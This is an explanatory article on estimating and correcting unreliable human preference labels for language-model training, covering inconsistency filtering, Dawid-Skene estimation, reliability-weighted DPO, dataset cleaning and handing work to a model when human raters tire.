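A low ratio means that the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, which isn't the same as giving a repeated item the same score. Suppose five prompts about cruelty to animals range from a tasteless joke to a graphic description. One rater gives them all 90, while another gives them between 20 and 95 according to severity. Unless their scores on other themes also differ a great deal, the second rater will have the higher ratio, even though that rater may have read more carefully.

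The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, with the majority deciding whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, 17 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent half of the raters could vote, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half could. They report no comparison with a random half of the raters, which would show how many verdicts flip simply because different people are voting.

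The paper's summary also says that filtering moves mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale. In the analysis, that figure is the gap between the mean ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves. The overall mean lies about midway between them, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

Stricter raters were more consistent (the correlation between the inconsistency ratio and average harm rating was −0.65), so filtering removes lenient raters more often than strict ones. This improves the verdicts if the lenient raters were inattentive, but worsens them if they were making finer distinctions. Race, sex, age, education, income and politics predicted hardly any of the inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't remove an entire demographic group, though that analysis had only 97 people and can't rule out small differences. The researchers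 didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, so the study doesn't show whether filtering improves one.

Judging raters by hidden repeats is the method least likely to discard minority views, because it checks each rater only against their own earlier answers. If a fifth of raters always prefer short answers, they will pass every repeat, but a developer who judges them by how often they agree with others will conclude that they are unreliable and may discard their preference.

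### Estimating reliability from overlapping labels

The best-known method of judging raters by agreement comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows a patient's true condition. For preference labels, the procedure goes like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each comparison as a first guess at the right answer.
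2. Estimate how often each rater departs from those guesses, and in which direction.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose Lena is correct 90% of the time and Omar and Piet are each correct 60% of the time. If Lena chooses the left-hand answer and the other two choose the right-hand one, Lena's choice contributes odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9 in favor of the left-hand answer. Omar's and Piet's choices divide those odds by (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, which leaves 4 to 1. The method therefore gives the left-hand answer, while a majority vote would give the right-hand one.

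It may seem odd that anyone can learn Lena's accuracy without an answer key, but the pattern of agreement contains that information. If mistakes are independent and the right answer is on the left half the time, Lena agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and Omar and Piet agree with each other 52% of the time. Define c for each pair of raters as twice their agreement minus 1, which gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Then

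(2 × Lena's accuracy − 1)² = c(Lena, Omar) × c(Lena, Piet) / c(Omar, Piet) = 0.64

The square root is 0.8, so Lena's accuracy is 90%.

The same arithmetic gives badly wrong estimates if mistakes aren't independent. Suppose Omar and Piet both always choose the longer answer, which is right 60% of the time. They now agree with each other on every comparison and still agree with Lena on 58%. The formula puts Lena's accuracy at 58% and theirs at 100%, so the method would discard the only careful labels. Tired raters who share a shortcut or consult the same chatbot could produce this pattern. Shared mistakes may also help explain why the method made the Louisiana volunteers' labels worse, though nobody has tested that.

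Gold items reduce the danger because they tie the estimates to answers from outside the pool. *Gravity Spy* (2016) describes a project that scores volunteers' reliability this way as they sort noise in gravitational-wave data. Whenever a volunteer labels an image from a "golden set", the project updates a table of that person's typical confusions. It uses these tables to combine volunteers' answers with a computer's and to decide when to promote someone to harder work.

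#### Reliability that changes

The original method gives each rater one set of error rates for the whole project. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) lets the error rates change after every label. The researchers applied this method to volunteers who looked for exploding stars in Galaxy Zoo Supernovae. One volunteer's reliability drifted early on and then fluctuated slightly. The reliability of others changed suddenly, and in at least one case it later returned to roughly its earlier level. The researchers think the longer trends are genuine because they rest on many observations. The model doesn't identify the cause of a change, such as fatigue, learning or loss of interest.

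A model that quickly tracks changes in a rater's accuracy has to rely on fewer labels. An estimate effectively based on the rater's last 20 answers will be at least as uncertain as a score on 20 gold items, while one based on the last 100 will be slow to reflect a drop in accuracy that lasts an afternoon.

#### Weighting preference labels

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), a training method based on Dawid and Skene's procedure. RGPO estimates the most likely verdict on each pair, drops pairs that look like ties, and gives the rest more weight when reliable raters agree. A unanimous pair counts about 1.7 times as much as one that splits equally reliable raters 3–2.

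The researchers trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. They combined RGPO with three training methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. RGPO raised 32 of the 36 scores in the main comparison and lowered four. For one model trained with DPO, the win rate on a set of difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Just dropping the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence raised it to 45.2%, so about half the gain didn't depend on estimating reliability.

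The largest improvements were in training runs that had gone wrong. In one, RGPO raised the win rate from 6.1% to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% the model scored before any of this training.

RGPO classed 29% of the pairs in one dataset and 32% in the other as ties, compared with about 12% when the researchers averaged the votes. Some of these pairs probably had no clear winner. On others, two groups of raters may have held opposite preferences, and dropping such pairs removes both groups' views.

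Most of the lowest reliability scores belonged to people who had labelled very few items. In a project with high turnover, newcomers could therefore look unreliable before they had labelled enough items to be judged. The second dataset didn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated everyone whose label appeared in the same position as one person.

The disagreements in this test were real, but nobody measured fatigue, and RGPO treats each rater's reliability as constant. If a rater is right 90% of the time for three hours and 60% of the time in the fourth, the average is 82.5%. A method that weights votes by the log odds that the rater is right, as Dawid and Skene's does in the simplest case, would give all of that rater's labels a weight of 1.55. The correct weights are 2.20 for the first three hours and 0.41 for the fourth, so the fourth-hour labels would count almost four times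 as much as they should.

### Cleaning a finished dataset

Methods that compare raters need several labels per item, but many preference datasets have only one. For those datasets, a developer can use AI models to look for suspicious labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods on four existing datasets. Some used a language model or reward models to check the labels, and others selected data by features such as prompt complexity. The researchers then trained a model on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a reward model that had not been used in the cleaning.

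Only one method raised the average score on all four datasets. It used six reward models to score both answers in each pair, and removed the pair if more than half of the models gave the higher score to the answer that the label ranked lower. Flipping those labels instead usually made the results worse.

| Dataset | Score without cleaning | After removing flagged pairs | After flipping flagged labels |
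|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing flagged labels is safer than flipping them because a flagged label may be correct. If 40 of 100 flagged labels are wrong, flipping them all leaves 60 wrong labels, while removing them all leaves none but discards 60 correct ones. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many vague or pointless prompts for which neither label would have been much use, so a developer would be wrong to blame the raters for all the flagged pairs.

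Most of the methods were less dependable. On UltraFeedback, only three of the 13 did better than leaving the data uncleaned. Yeh and Li also report how often a language model judged answers from a model trained on the cleaned data to be at least as good as those from a model trained on the uncleaned data. For the best method, the figure was 65% to 77%, but this measure counts ties as successes. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties and each model won half of the rest, the figure would be 60%.

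The test is also somewhat circular, because reward models chose which human labels to remove and another reward model judged the result. If all of these models tend to score confident answers higher, removing labels from raters who disliked confident answers would look like an improvement. Yeh and Li compared a person's judgments with the language model's on 50 examples and found good agreement, but they acknowledge that without known correct labels, nobody can count how many good labels a method removed. They also didn't measure or simulate fatigue, and the labels in UltraFeedback came from a language model, so fatigue couldn't have affected them.

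### Training that allows for wrong labels

Instead of removing doubtful labels, a developer can train on all of them and allow for errors. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that a rater first forms a true preference and that something, such as a distraction, then sometimes reverses the label. The chance of a reversal, ε, depends on the item:

P(recorded label favours A) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

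Here p is the chance that the rater truly prefers A. If p is 90% and ε is 30%, then 66% of the recorded labels will favour A. Training fits this formula to the data, so the model can learn p = 90% although the recorded share is 66%. When ε is 50%, the label contains no information, so it has no effect on training. Above 50%, the label can count as evidence for the other answer during training.

The method estimates ε from features such as answer length and how improbable the text is under the language model. Xu and colleagues tested it by flipping up to 40% of the labels in two datasets. The table gives the share of untouched UltraFeedback test pairs that a small model then ranked correctly.

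| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Best competing method | Xu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |

The method did about as well with 40% of the labels flipped as with 20%. This was possible because the researchers generated the flips with a formula based on features of the answers, and the correction learned a formula of the same type. They made the task somewhat harder by letting the correction see only the length features. The method might also work on tired people's labels if they make mistakes on long answers in a regular way, but it couldn't do much about a rater who had started guessing.

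The gain was smaller when the researchers judged the trained model's answers. On UltraFeedback, the model's win rate with 40% of the labels flipped was 69.8%, against 67.3% for the best competitor. With no added flips, its win rate was slightly below that of ordinary DPO. The gain was much larger on the second dataset, from 54.1% to 78.6% at the highest level of flipping.

The published formula also doesn't account for who gave the label or when, though a developer who knows that a label came from the fourth hour of a shift could add that to the features. Reversed labels are also hard to distinguish from unusual preferences. If raters really do prefer short answers on some topic, a correction based on length could wrongly reverse their choices.

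Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, test a method that compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar texts during training. It then ignores a set share of all labels, choosing those that fit the predictions worst. The method is based on the assumption that correct labels fit better than wrong ones. When the researchers deliberately flipped some labels, it reduced the reward model's mean squared error on one dataset from 0.083 to 0.063. The developer has to decide what share of labels to ignore, and the best share was close to the true share of flipped labels, which nobody knows for real data.

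The researchers also used an automatic tool to estimate errors in real datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The SHP figure is very unlikely to be an error rate, because randomly assigned labels would be about 50% wrong. The tool probably flagged many labels that were hard to predict, including some that came from real differences in taste.

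A developer could test all these methods on real fatigue by taking a few thousand pairs that people labelled late in long shifts and having several rested raters relabel them without seeing the first verdict. It could then run each method on the original labels and count how many mistakes the method fixed and how many good labels it removed or reversed. This wouldn't settle matters of taste, but it would provide the count that Yeh and Li couldn't make.

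### Passing work to a model when a person tires

Correcting labels afterwards wastes some of the money spent on them. Mou and colleagues studied how to avoid collecting poor labels. In their system, an AI model either answers each item or passes it to a person. Earlier systems usually treated the person as equally reliable all day. Theirs accounts for how far the person is into the sequence of work, and one version also uses whether that person's recent answers were right.

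The researchers tested it on the photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, with simulated workers who followed the accuracy curves of three real ones. This version raised the combined accuracy of person and model by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points over a system that ignored time. When the researchers replayed the three workers' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. Each worker gave only 200 answers, so the smallest of these gains could be due to chance. This replay is the closest any of the correction methods comes to a test on real decline, although nobody knows whether fatigue caused the decline.

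The researchers trained the system on each worker's own accuracy curve, which a vendor wouldn't have. When they removed feedback on whether the worker's answers were right, the system lost at most 0.36 points, so most of the gain came from the curve, which showed in advance when that worker's accuracy would decline. Feedback helped more when the worker departed from the expected curve, but it still added at most about 0.6 points in the case the paper highlights.

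The other tests used only simulated people. For chest X-rays, the researchers modelled a radiologist's working week on a study of fatigue, then exaggerated the changes to make the methods easier to tell apart. The average score rose from 0.792 to 0.837 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For hate speech, they invented three patterns of change, and accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points. Mou and colleagues say the system needs testing with real clinicians and moderators before anyone relies on it for important decisions.

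The system would be harder to use for preference rating because it needs data on whether the person's answers were right, and a preference project has that only for gold items. At 1.7 gold items per shift, the feedback would arrive far too slowly to catch a bad hour. The system also can't detect that someone has recovered if it has stopped sending them work, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending the person an occasional item to check. They also warn that employers could use such records to monitor individuals.

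Passing a comparison to a model also makes little sense if the developer is paying for a human opinion because it doesn't trust the model's. A vendor with many raters could instead send the comparison to whichever rater is most reliable at that moment. Mou and colleagues propose a similar extension to several experts but haven't tested it.
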